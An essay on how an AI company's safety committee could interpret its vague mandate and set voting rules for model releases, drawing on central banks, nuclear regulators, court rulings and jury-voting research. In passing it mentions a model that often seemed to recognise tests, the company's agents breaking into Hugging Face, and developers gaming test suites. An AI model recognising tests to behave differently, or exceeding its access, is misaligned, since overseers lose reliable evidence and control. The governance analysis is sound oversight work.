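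Panels that review medicines answer questions written for each case, which leaves more room for the wording to influence the vote. In November 2020, the FDA consulted a panel about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. One large trial had suggested a benefit, but an almost identical one had not. The agency asked whether the successful trial, viewed without regard to the other, was strong evidence that the drug worked. Even with that wording, only one member said yes, while eight said no and two were uncertain. The following June, the FDA approved the drug on grounds it had never asked the panel to vote on. The drug reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency considered that reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

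## How have central banks and regulators given vague mandates a working meaning?

More tests of GPT-6 Astra could not have settled how much risk the mandate of OpenAI's committee allows, or whether a rise in online fraud counts as a safety issue. Those questions require someone to decide what the mandate means. If a board puts this off until its members disagree about releasing a model, they will argue about the meaning when they already know which reading gives the result they want.

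A board can reduce this problem with a standing interpretation, a written reading of its mandate that it adopts in advance and applies to every case until it changes the text. The US Federal Reserve has had one since 2012. The British government sets a numerical target for its central bank, and US nuclear regulators kept a vague legal standard but added numerical goals under it. American courts have also narrowed some safety mandates through rulings in individual lawsuits.

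### The Federal Reserve wrote its own interpretation

In 1977 Congress told the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but did not define these goals. For decades the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, had no public definition of them either.

The transcript of the Federal Reserve's July 1996 policy meeting records Alan Greenspan, the chairman, describing price stability as a state in which expected price changes don't affect the decisions of businesses and households. Janet Yellen, then a governor, asked him for a number. He said zero, if inflation was properly measured. Yellen thought it wasn't, and suggested moving towards 2%. Most of the committee accepted 2% for the time being, and Greenspan warned them not to disclose the figure. The members had an understanding, but the public couldn't hold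 them to it and new members had no written definition to consult.

The committee finally published a statement of its goals in January 2012, under Ben Bernanke. The statement set a longer-run inflation goal of 2%. One member, Daniel Tarullo, abstained because he doubted that it would be much use.

The current version, the Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025), is little more than a page long. It still has a number for inflation but none for employment, and the committee explains why. Monetary policy is the main influence on inflation over the long run, so the committee can choose a figure and be judged by it. The highest sustainable level of employment depends mostly on other things, changes over time and is "not directly measurable", so the committee promises to assess it from a wide range of indicators and to treat each assessment as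 uncertain.

The two goals can conflict, for example when inflation is too high and unemployment is rising. The committee then follows a "balanced approach", which takes into account how far each goal is from being met and how long meeting it would take. This approach doesn't set a weight for each goal, so a member who wants to raise rates and a member who wants to cut them could both say they were following the statement.

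Committee members agree on the statement but still disagree about rates. They unanimously reaffirmed it in January 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Open Market Committee Reaffirms Its "Statement On Longer-Run Goals* (2026). In October, two members pushed for a rate rise at a meeting that left rates unchanged, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). But members now start from the same 2% inflation goal, which they could not take for granted in 1996.

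A standing interpretation can also be wrong. In 2020, after years of inflation mostly below 2%, the committee decided to aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while after a long period below it. It also decided to respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from the maximum, so low unemployment would no longer be a reason in itself to raise rates. Within a year inflation was well above 2%, but the committee did not raise rates until March 2022.

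Critics blamed the new text for the delay. Defenders replied that the committee had mistaken the inflation for a temporary problem, and could have made the same mistake under the old text. Both may be right, and the two causes are hard to separate because either would have led to delay. The committee removed both changes in August 2025. *The FOMC's new policy strategy statement is an improvement*, a commentary on the revision, approved of dropping a strategy designed for an economy with low interest rates and low inflation.

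The committee had written its 2020 text for the problems of the previous decade. A safety board could easily do the same. If OpenAI's committee had adopted an interpretation of its mandate in 2024, the text might have focused on people misusing chatbots, and it would then have given little guidance when the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face two years later.

The Fed guards against this by reviewing the statement every January and planning a full public review roughly every five years. The most recent public review took up part of five consecutive committee meetings and drew on ten staff papers (Federal Reserve, 2025). The committee continued the discussion in July and approved the new text unanimously (Federal Reserve, *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement*, 2025). That is a lot of work for a one-page statement, but the committee will apply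 it to dozens of decisions.

### The British government sets the number

Parliament ranked the Bank of England's goals in the Bank of England Act 1998. The Bank must maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. This ranking gives policymakers clearer guidance than the Fed's "balanced approach" when the goals conflict.

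The Act also requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year, in a letter of instructions to the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee called a remit. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (2024), Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, set the inflation target at 2% and made it symmetric, so that the committee should take inflation of 1% as seriously as inflation of 3%. Her successor, John Healey, confirmed the same target in October 2026, even though inflation had reached 3.1% in August, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). A Treasury official attends the committee's meetings but cannot vote.

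If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the Bank's Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why inflation moved, what the committee is doing about it, when inflation should return to target, and how the committee has traded off inflation against swings in output. The Governor writes again if inflation is still that far out three months later. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* describes the system, which dates from 1997, as a formal mechanism of transparency and accountability.

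Two such exchanges took place in 2026. When inflation reached 3.3% in March, the Bank of England (2026) published a letter setting out the causes and the committee's response. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip to 3.1% and then return to 3.3% because of energy costs from the war in Iran. The August figure led to another letter in September.

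Under the remit, the 1% and 3% thresholds only mark the point at which the Governor owes an explanation. They "do not define a target range", so the committee cannot treat everything between them as good enough. This distinction would be useful to a safety board, which could require people to explain a breach of a threshold without also dictating what they do about it.

The target doesn't settle the committee's hardest judgment, which is how quickly to bring inflation back after a shock. If energy prices jump, one member might want inflation back at 2% within a year, even though many people would lose their jobs, while another would accept three years. Both positions are legitimate because the remit allows inflation to miss the target temporarily. The committee only has to explain its choice.

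The letters' effect is hard to judge, and they did not stop inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022. Their frequency was also hard to predict. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a percentage point from target 40% to 60% of the time, but the Governor didn't have to write the first letter for ten years, as the Bank told a parliamentary inquiry (summarised in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026). A safety board choosing a similar trigger should expect to set it at the wrong level at first.

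The Bank also told the inquiry that a yearly remit is unusual. Many countries review theirs perhaps every five years, and the central bank sets the target alone or together with the government. A yearly remit gives politicians more chances to move the target, but British chancellors have kept it at 2% since December 2003, when Gordon Brown replaced a target of 2.5% on one price index with 2% on another. Inflation was lower on the new index, so the committee went from roughly on target to below it without any change in actual prices. Choosing the measure of inflation therefore gives some of the same power as choosing the target number.

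An AI safety board would first need someone to fill the Treasury's role and set a numerical limit. OpenAI's managers can't do it, because the committee exists to check them. The OpenAI Foundation's board could, but almost all its members also sit on the board of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the committee's powers in detail but didn't define "safety and security". A legislature would have the clearest authority to set a limit, but a board may wait a long time for one to do so.

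### Nuclear regulators put numbers beneath a verbal standard

US law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, a phrase Congress never defined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, generally presumed that a plant gave adequate protection if it complied with the commission's detailed regulations. Those regulations specified what engineers had to build without specifying how safe the finished plant had to be.

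The question became urgent after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In 1986 the commission published safety goals, stated first in words and then in numbers. The goals stated in words were that living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to a person's risk of death or illness, and that the risk to society should be no worse than that from other practical ways of generating electricity.

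The commission then defined "significantly" numerically. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes, a limit of about 2 in a million a year.

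Engineers can't easily check a plant's design against a figure like that, because it depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. The commission later accepted a simpler goal, that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies.

A safety board could define its mandate in the same way. It would start with the verbal standard, "safety and security", then set a limit on the risk of severe harm, and then specify the results it would need to see in particular tests. Each level is easier to measure than the one before but further from what people care about, so somebody has to check that the test results are still good evidence about the risk, and that the risk limit still reflects "safety and security".

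The commission mostly used the goals to judge whether its general rules were strict enough and whether a proposed new rule was worth having. The legal standard still applied, so a plant was not automatically unsafe in law if it missed a goal or automatically licensed if it met them all. This kept a doubtful estimate from deciding a case by itself, but it also let the commission set a goal aside when the goal was inconvenient.

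A more serious weakness is that both health goals count only deaths near the plant. In the Fukushima disaster of 2011, radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. An accident like that could devastate a region and barely count against the goals. This weakness affected a decision in 2014, when the NRC considered whether to make plants move used fuel out of crowded cooling pools sooner. Its staff compared the risk with the safety goals, found it very small and advised against further work. The commission agreed, over the objection of its chair, Allison Macfarlane. Critics pointed out that the main danger from a fire in a fuel pool is contaminated land, which the goals don't count.

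OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage, so it would cover an evacuation on that scale. It would not cover harms that are hard to measure in casualties or dollars, such as a slow loss of trust in elections. A board that adopts a numerical threshold should write down which harms it doesn't cover and who will monitor them.

### Courts narrowed the words

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia, and OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

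The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980 by five votes to four, in a case known as the *Benzene* decision. The statute defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car. OSHA therefore had to show that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit before it could lower that limit. The fifth justice, William Rehnquist, thought the main provision was so vague that Congress had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to the agency.

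Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapor would be fatal might well be. He declined to set a threshold between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. OSHA later used one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as its guide.

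The ruling also required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, although the agency could lean towards protection when it interpreted uncertain science. OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per thousand workers, and in 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million that it had originally wanted. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposure above that level during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

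OSHA caused some of that delay, since it could have estimated the risk in 1978. Still, the case shows that putting the burden of proof on those who want protection can delay it. It also shows how slowly litigation defines a term. "Safe" had been in the statute since 1970, and for ten years nobody knew that it required a finding of significant risk.

Another court ruling, in 1987, limited when the NRC could consider cost. The commission had adopted a rule on when it would make existing plants add new safety equipment, and the rule let it take cost into account. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the commission could not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but could consider it when deciding whether to demand more than that. The court threw out the rule because its wording did not clearly separate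 the two decisions. The commission rewrote the rule, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

This gives a regulator a minimum level of safety that companies must meet whatever the expense. The regulator compares costs with benefits only for improvements beyond that minimum. The court didn't say where the minimum was, so the commission could still argue about whether adequate protection required a particular pump. But everyone knew that cost could be considered only if the pump wasn't required.

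The same structure would help a safety board that is divided over a hacking model that could help both hospitals and criminals. With a floor, the board would first ask whether the risk of severe harm is too high for any benefit to justify. If it is, the board withholds the model. If not, it also considers the hospitals' interests. Help for defenders can still matter below the floor if it makes severe harm less likely, but the company has to include that effect in the risk estimate and support it with evidence.

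In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court changed who decides what such words mean. Since 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

Agencies kept some freedom, because Congress can still give one the power to define a term. One of the Court's examples was a law that requires companies to report a "substantial safety hazard" at a nuclear facility and leaves the NRC to define that phrase. Congress can also use a flexible word such as "reasonable", and a judge then checks only that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. "Adequate" is arguably another such word.

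*Loper Bright* applies to government agencies, not company safety boards, but its drafting lesson carries over. If a mandate doesn't say who interprets it, a later reviewer may read it from scratch and set aside the board's decisions. Adding "as the committee defines" to the California memorandum would have made clear that the committee decides what "safety and security" means. It would also have given the committee more power over its own remit, which the company or the attorney general might have resisted.

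A board could build up precedents without a court by writing reasons for each decision and following them in later cases. This works well for Meta's Oversight Board, which can choose from a huge number of disputes about posts. A safety board has far fewer cases, so its precedents would take a long time to cover the questions it faces, and a precedent about one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next. Precedent is therefore better suited to filling gaps in a written interpretation than to replacing it.

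### Do numbers mislead?

A numerical threshold can look more exact than the knowledge it is based on. In December 2012, the Fed promised to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%. Unemployment fell faster than the Fed expected, partly because people had given up looking for work. By early 2014 it was down to 6.7%, but the economy was still weak. The Fed dropped the threshold that March and did not raise rates until the end of 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

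The Fed could see its mistake because the government publishes the unemployment rate every month. A limit on the risk of a catastrophe is much harder to check. If a board sets a limit of 1% per release and the true risk is 5%, a year with ten releases will probably pass without a disaster. Members would probably find a quiet year reassuring, but they would learn very little from it about whether their estimates were any good.

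A number also gives people something to aim at. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. If a board announces that it will release any model that fails fewer than 1% of a set of tests, developers can train the model on similar tests until it passes, though the model may be no safer in other situations. Models can also recognise tests, as Astra often seemed to, which makes a good score harder to interpret even if nobody meant to cheat.

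An unwritten standard will shift under pressure. Burton Abrams has used the White House tapes to show that President Richard Nixon, who wanted low unemployment before the 1972 election, pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep monetary policy loose. Burns had no published inflation goal to point to. Inflation passed 12% in 1974. Pressure was not the only cause. Athanasios Orphanides has argued from the data available at the time that officials overestimated how much room the economy had to grow. An inflation target would not have corrected that mistake, but it would have made the high inflation harder to excuse.

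Written standards also change. The Fed revised its statement twice in five years, and Anthropic withdrew its written commitment to pause training. But in both cases, outsiders could compare the old text with the new and ask for the reasons. If a board's members merely become used to a 3% risk after years of accepting 1%, there may be no texts to compare, and the members themselves may not notice the change.

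It seems best for a board to write its standard down but set firm numbers only for things it can measure repeatedly, such as how often outside testers get past the safeguards. A rough limit on the chance of a catastrophe still helps the board see whether two members are applying very different standards, but nobody should treat the difference between 0.9% and 1.1% as meaningful. To make the tests harder to game, the board can keep some of them secret from developers and reserve the right to hold back a model that passes every test, a right that OpenAI's committee already has.

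### Arguing about the standard when no case is waiting

On 28 October 2026, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh announced that one of the FOMC's usual eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with broad strategy. He said he anticipated no vote on interest rates and no policy statement at that meeting, and expected two such meetings in 2028 (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). The Federal Reserve (2026) published a revised calendar two weeks later, which puts the first strategy meeting on 26 and 27 October 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026).

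Warsh's reason was that a committee needs time for "thinking anew about big questions" as well as for following the latest data. He called the schedule an institutional choice that affects the quality of the committee's decisions. The Fed rewrote its statement in 2025 during ordinary meetings, so separate ones aren't necessary. They may still help, because members who must set a rate the same day have a reason to prefer the reading of the mandate that supports their vote.

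Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, raises practical objections to having the Fed make fewer rate decisions. The right interest rate keeps changing between meetings, so he expects larger rate changes and perhaps more emergency ones. He considers the reform minor, though, and notes that the Fed could still change rates at a strategy meeting if it had to.

Most of this wouldn't be a problem for a safety board. It reviews a model when the company has one ready, so a strategy meeting takes members' time but doesn't displace a scheduled decision. It is harder to find a time when no release is pending. Members of OpenAI's committee will usually know what the company is training, and a member who is worried about the next model could try to write a standard that it would fail. The board can reduce this temptation by applying any change only to models whose safety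 tests have not yet begun. It should handle any emergency that comes up on the day of the meeting in a separate session.

No one has yet seen how the Fed's version works. The case for strategy meetings rests on ordinary reasoning about incentives and on how easy they are to try.

### What a safety board could copy

The Fed's method suits an AI safety board best because it doesn't require a new law, an outside body willing to set a number, or a long run of cases. OpenAI's committee could adopt a standing interpretation of its mandate at its next meeting, and as far as outsiders can tell, it currently lacks one.

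A board that interprets its own mandate can stretch or shrink it. A timid committee might define safety so narrowly that it never had to confront management. The OpenAI Foundation's board and the attorneys general should therefore see the committee's interpretation before it takes effect. California is already entitled to advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and a new interpretation could well be one. Publishing the interpretation would also help, because members would find it harder to depart from it quietly.

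One page is enough if it covers the questions members would otherwise argue about during a release. The wording and figures below are invented, and a board could reasonably choose others.

| Question | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| What counts as safety and security? | Death, injury, serious economic damage, theft of model weights, and lasting harm to users' mental health. Revenue and reputation do not count. |
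| What do we measure risk against? | The risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. We also add up the risk from all releases in a year. |
| How much risk of severe harm is too much? | More than about 1% for one release or 3% for a year. No benefit can justify exceeding these limits. |
| When do benefits count? | Only within those limits. We then weigh smaller harms against benefits to the public, including people who defend against attacks. |
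| Who must prove what? | The company must show that a release is within the limits. A member who remains unsure votes to hold. |
| What evidence do we need? | Before testing starts, we tell staff which results would satisfy us. Passing every test does not guarantee release. |
| What do these limits leave out? | Harms that we cannot count, such as damage to elections. One member reports on these before each decision. |
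| When must we explain ourselves? | If a released model does much more harm than we expected, the chair writes to the Foundation's board within 30 days, with the causes and our response. |
| What if we read this page differently? | Each member records their reading with the decision. We settle the difference at the next strategy meeting. |
| When can we change it? | Every January, and only for models whose safety tests have not begun. |

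A board that counts only added risk will become more permissive whenever a rival releases something dangerous, so a strict member might insist on counting all of the risk. The yearly limit could also lead managers to rush a model through before other releases use up the allowance. If the board finds this happening, it could drop the yearly limit and lower the limit for each release.

Two members who accept every line of the page may also disagree about a particular model because they estimate its risk differently. But they would at least know that they need more evidence rather than another argument about the mandate.

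## How many votes should it take to release a model?

Board members who read the mandate the same way and have studied the same evidence can still split three to two over whether to release a model. The outcome then depends on the board's voting rule, which sets how many votes a decision needs and the default if no option gets that many. OpenAI's public documents don't specify either for its committee.

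The high stakes are a reason to require a large majority, but Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* that if the required majority is too high, the board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. They don't say how high is too high, but some eighteenth-century mathematics helps answer that.

### What a majority can be trusted to get right

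In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, that members make their mistakes independently, and that they vote for what they believe. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. This result is the Condorcet jury theorem.

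If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three, 94% in a group of five and 98% in a group of nine. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

A safety board also needs to know which mistakes it will make. Suppose each member of a five-person board is right 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. A model is "unsafe" here if correctly applying the board's mandate would mean holding it back.

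| Votes needed to release | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

If three votes are enough, the company releases an unsafe model whenever at least three members wrongly judge it safe. The chance of this is 5.8%. Requiring four votes lowers the chance of releasing an unsafe model to 0.7%, but the company then releases a safe model only 74% of the time, because at least four members must recognise that it is safe.

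### When is a fourth vote worth having?

The three-vote and four-vote rules lead to different decisions only when exactly three members vote to release. That happens with 5.12% of unsafe models and 20.48% of safe ones, which is four times as often. Let p be the chance, before anyone votes, that a model reaching the board is unsafe. Let R be the cost of a wrongful release and H the cost of a wrongful hold. The fourth vote is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes:

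0.0512 × p × R > 0.2048 × (1 − p) × H

This simplifies to R/H > 4(1 − p)/p. If 10% of the models that reach the board are unsafe, a wrongful release must be more than 36 times as bad as a wrongful hold for requiring a fourth vote to be worthwhile. For every 1,000 models the board reviews, that requirement would prevent about five wrongful releases and cause about 184 wrongful holds.

Requiring a fifth vote is much harder to justify. The same calculation gives 64(1 − p)/p, so a wrongful release would have to be more than 576 times as bad.

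Whether a wrongful release is more than 36 times as bad as a wrongful hold depends heavily on how long the hold lasts. Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but most unsafe models would not cause it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongly released model has a 5% chance of doing $200 billion of damage, an expected cost of $10 billion, and that holding back a safe model costs the public $100 million a week. A two-week hold would then cost $200 million, making the wrongful release 50 times as bad, so requiring a fourth vote would be worthwhile. If the hold lasted three months, the ratio would be about eight, and a simple majority would be better.

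The answer also depends on which models the board reviews. The bar falls from 36 to 4 if half of them are unsafe, and rises to 396 if only 1% are. A board that reviews only models at OpenAI's Critical threshold therefore has a better case for a four-vote rule than one that reviews every minor update.

### When members share a blind spot

One of Condorcet's assumptions is that members are as good at recognising unsafe models as safe ones. But a dangerous flaw may be hard to find, especially if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose members correctly identify 90% of safe models but only 60% of unsafe ones. A three-vote rule then releases 32% of unsafe models and holds under 1% of safe ones, while a four-vote rule releases 9% and holds 8%. With 10% of models unsafe, requiring the fourth vote is now worthwhile if a wrongful release is about three times as bad as a wrongful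 hold, rather than 36 times. This is probably the best argument for a stricter rule, because a safety board has good reason to think that it misses dangers more often than it imagines them.

Members usually read the same staff reports, so their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that for 5% of unsafe models, staff miss the danger so completely that every member votes to release. If members are still 80% accurate in all other cases, the board releases 10.5% of unsafe models under a three-vote rule, 5.6% under a four-vote rule and 5.03% under a unanimity rule. Neither a different voting rule nor a larger board can bring the figure below 5%.

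A shared mistake also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a model is safe. If members judged independently and 10% of models were unsafe, a model approved by a 5–0 vote would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being unsafe. With the misleading reports, the chance is about 1 in 60. To reduce it further, the board needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same staff and tests.

### How unanimity can hide doubts

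Condorcet also assumed that members vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that a unanimity rule gives them a reason to vote otherwise. In their model of criminal juries, requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, even though many people think it protects the innocent. A larger jury may also be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent defendant.

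A vote matters only if it changes the result. Under a unanimity rule, a juror who votes to acquit changes the result only if all the others vote to convict. If the others judged the evidence independently, their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, so a doubtful juror may reason that it is better to convict. But if every doubtful juror reasons like this, a unanimous verdict no longer shows that every juror found the evidence convincing.

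The same thing can happen on a safety board. Suppose releasing a model takes all five votes, 10% of models are unsafe, and a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful hold. If one member has doubts, her vote matters only if her four colleagues all vote to release the model. If they are voting on their honest judgments, the odds that the model is safe are 576 to 1 even after she accounts for her own doubts, so she should vote for release.

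She can't rely on this reasoning completely, because her colleagues may be hiding doubts too. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, doubters on this board would settle on voting for release about 24% of the time. The company would then release 0.9% of unsafe models and hold 56% of safe ones. The four-vote rule lowers these figures to 0.7% and 26%, because it gives doubters no reason to hide their views. Under that rule, a doubter's vote matters only if exactly one colleague also votes to hold the model. The odds that the model is safe are then 36 to 1, which is too low to justify release when wrongly releasing a model is 50 times as bad as wrongly holding a safe one.

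Nobody on a real board would calculate that 24%, but a lone objector might still give way, thinking that four able colleagues can't all have missed something.

The argument depends on what happens when the vote isn't unanimous. Feddersen and Pesendorfer assumed that the jury then acquits, but in most American courts a divided jury leads to a mistrial and the prosecution can try the case again. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added mistrials to the model, and separately let jurors communicate before voting. With either change, there are general conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Mistrials help because a lone doubter can only send the case back to be tried again, rather than force an acquittal against everyone else's judgment.

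So requiring a unanimous vote is most dangerous when a single objection settles the decision, and less so when the board responds to a split vote by ordering more tests.

### What people did in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with colored balls. A red jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and a blue jar held the reverse. The experimenters picked a jar at random, and each member of a group of three or six privately saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted on which jar it was. In some sessions a majority could choose red, while in others choosing red required a unanimous vote, as convicting a defendant does.

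Someone who sees a blue ball should think the jar is probably blue. Under the unanimity rule, the theory predicts that such a person will still vote red 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. The participants did so about 36% and 48% of the time. Many people therefore voted against their own evidence, although those in groups of six did so less often than predicted.

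If everyone had voted as the theory predicts, groups of three would have wrongly chosen red about 14% of the time and groups of six about 19%. At participants' actual voting rates, the figures are about 17% and 7%, so the larger group makes this mistake less often. Unanimity also led to fewer wrongful choices of red than majority rule did, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. The experiment supports their account of how individuals vote much more than their warning about wrongful convictions.

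In some sessions the group held a non-binding straw vote first. Participants mostly reported their ball honestly in the straw vote, then tended to follow its result in the real vote.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) put participants in groups of nine, again with jars and private draws that pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. The groups decided by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the right answer, while in others the payments gave members conflicting interests. Some groups voted without communicating, while others could first exchange messages freely by computer.

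For nine people who share the same aim and cannot talk, the theory predicts that a majority vote will be wrong about 10% of the time and a unanimous vote about 34% of the time. In the silent groups, the voting rules produced significantly different results, in the directions the theory predicted. When people could talk, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. Participants generally told the whole group what they had seen, even though some had a reason to mislead it. Once everyone knows roughly how many red and blue balls the group has drawn, most people will agree on the answer, so requiring nine votes instead of five makes little difference.

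Discussion will probably help a safety board less than it helped these groups. A participant could report "I saw a blue ball" in a few words, and all the balls were equally informative. A board member's doubt about a monitoring system is much harder to convey, and colleagues may disagree about how much weight it deserves. Talking also took little time or effort in the laboratory. Busy board members may stop talking as soon as they have enough votes, in which case the number required affects how much they discuss.

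*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, describes a mathematical model of a committee whose members, at each stage, either vote for one of two options or wait for more information. The process ends when one option has enough votes. Impatient members can more easily end it too early under a simple majority than under a stricter rule. On a board of five, three members who are tired of waiting can end the testing if three votes are enough, but if the rule requires four, they also need a more patient colleague's vote. In this model, stricter rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

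Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that a unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". One reason may be that it gives each member a veto. If a colleague is known to look for any excuse to hold a model, a member who favors release may keep quiet about a small doubt that the board ought to hear. A four-vote rule seems a reasonable compromise because it prevents three members from rushing the decision and one member from blocking it.

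### When there are more than two options

A safety board can usually choose among releasing a model, holding it, and releasing it with conditions, so it is possible that no option will get a majority. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee faced this problem in August 2025, when inflation was rising and the job market was weakening.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members and normally votes on a proposition from its chair, Governor Andrew Bailey. According to *Monetary Policy Summary and Minutes August 2025* (2025), he proposed cutting the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4%. Four members, including Bailey, voted for the cut. Four preferred to keep the rate at 4.25%, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted to cut it by half a point, to 3.75%.

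Bailey then asked the committee to choose between 4% and 4.25%. Taylor voted for the smaller cut because he preferred it to no cut, and it passed by five votes to four. Morningstar's *Bank of England Cuts Interest Rates to 4% in Close Vote* called it the first such gridlock since the committee began in 1997.

By law, the chair has a second, casting vote if there is a tie. MNI's *BoE Review* (2025), written by market analysts, said that Bailey technically could have used his position as chair to settle the first ballot. Whether that ballot was a tie is debatable, because the two leading options had four supporters each, but the proposition had four members for it and five against. The second ballot avoided the question and showed that a majority preferred the cut to no change.

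It worked because the options had a natural order. Anyone who wanted a large cut would probably prefer a small one to none. With options like these, the choice of the middle member, here the fifth of nine, will beat any other option in a direct vote.

Suppose two members of a safety board want to release a model, two want to hold it, and one wants to release it only to vetted users. If the board starts by eliminating the option with the fewest first-choice votes, it will drop the limited release. But if the other four members all rank the limited release second, it would beat either alternative three votes to two in a head-to-head vote. The board should therefore compare the options in pairs before eliminating any.

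Pairwise votes don't always produce a winner. A member might rank a limited release last because it would expose the public to theft of the model while helping very few people. If enough members have unusual rankings like this one, a majority can prefer release to a limited release, a limited release to a hold, and a hold to release. Condorcet found this problem too. Whoever picks the last pair can then pick the winner, so the board needs a default that doesn't leave the choice to the chair.

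### Who wins a tie?

The California memorandum leaves unclear whether a tied vote of OpenAI's committee would block a release or let it through. With four members who are each right 80% of the time, the difference is large:

| What happens if the vote is 2–2 | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds the model | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| The company releases the model | 18.1% | 2.7% |
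| The chair has a casting vote | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Changing the default for a tied vote from hold to release multiplies wrongful releases almost sevenfold. Giving the chair a casting vote guarantees a decision, but it makes a four-member board exactly as accurate as a three-member one. It also gives considerable power to whoever appoints the chair. Since wrongly releasing a model is usually worse than wrongly holding one, a tied safety board should hold the model.

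US commissions with an even number of members have tried several default outcomes for tied votes. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party can hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation or find a violation, so a three-to-three split ends a case without a penalty. Congress wanted to stop either party from using the commission against the other, but the rule also means that the commission often can't act. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who thought it had stopped doing its job, calculated in 2017 that members had deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and on 30% in cases closed in 2016.

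The US International Trade Commission also has six seats, but a tie there has the opposite effect. When members split evenly on whether unfairly priced imports have injured an American industry, the law treats the tie as a finding of injury, which allows extra duties on the imports. Congress evidently considered it worse to leave an injured industry without help than to protect one that didn't need it.

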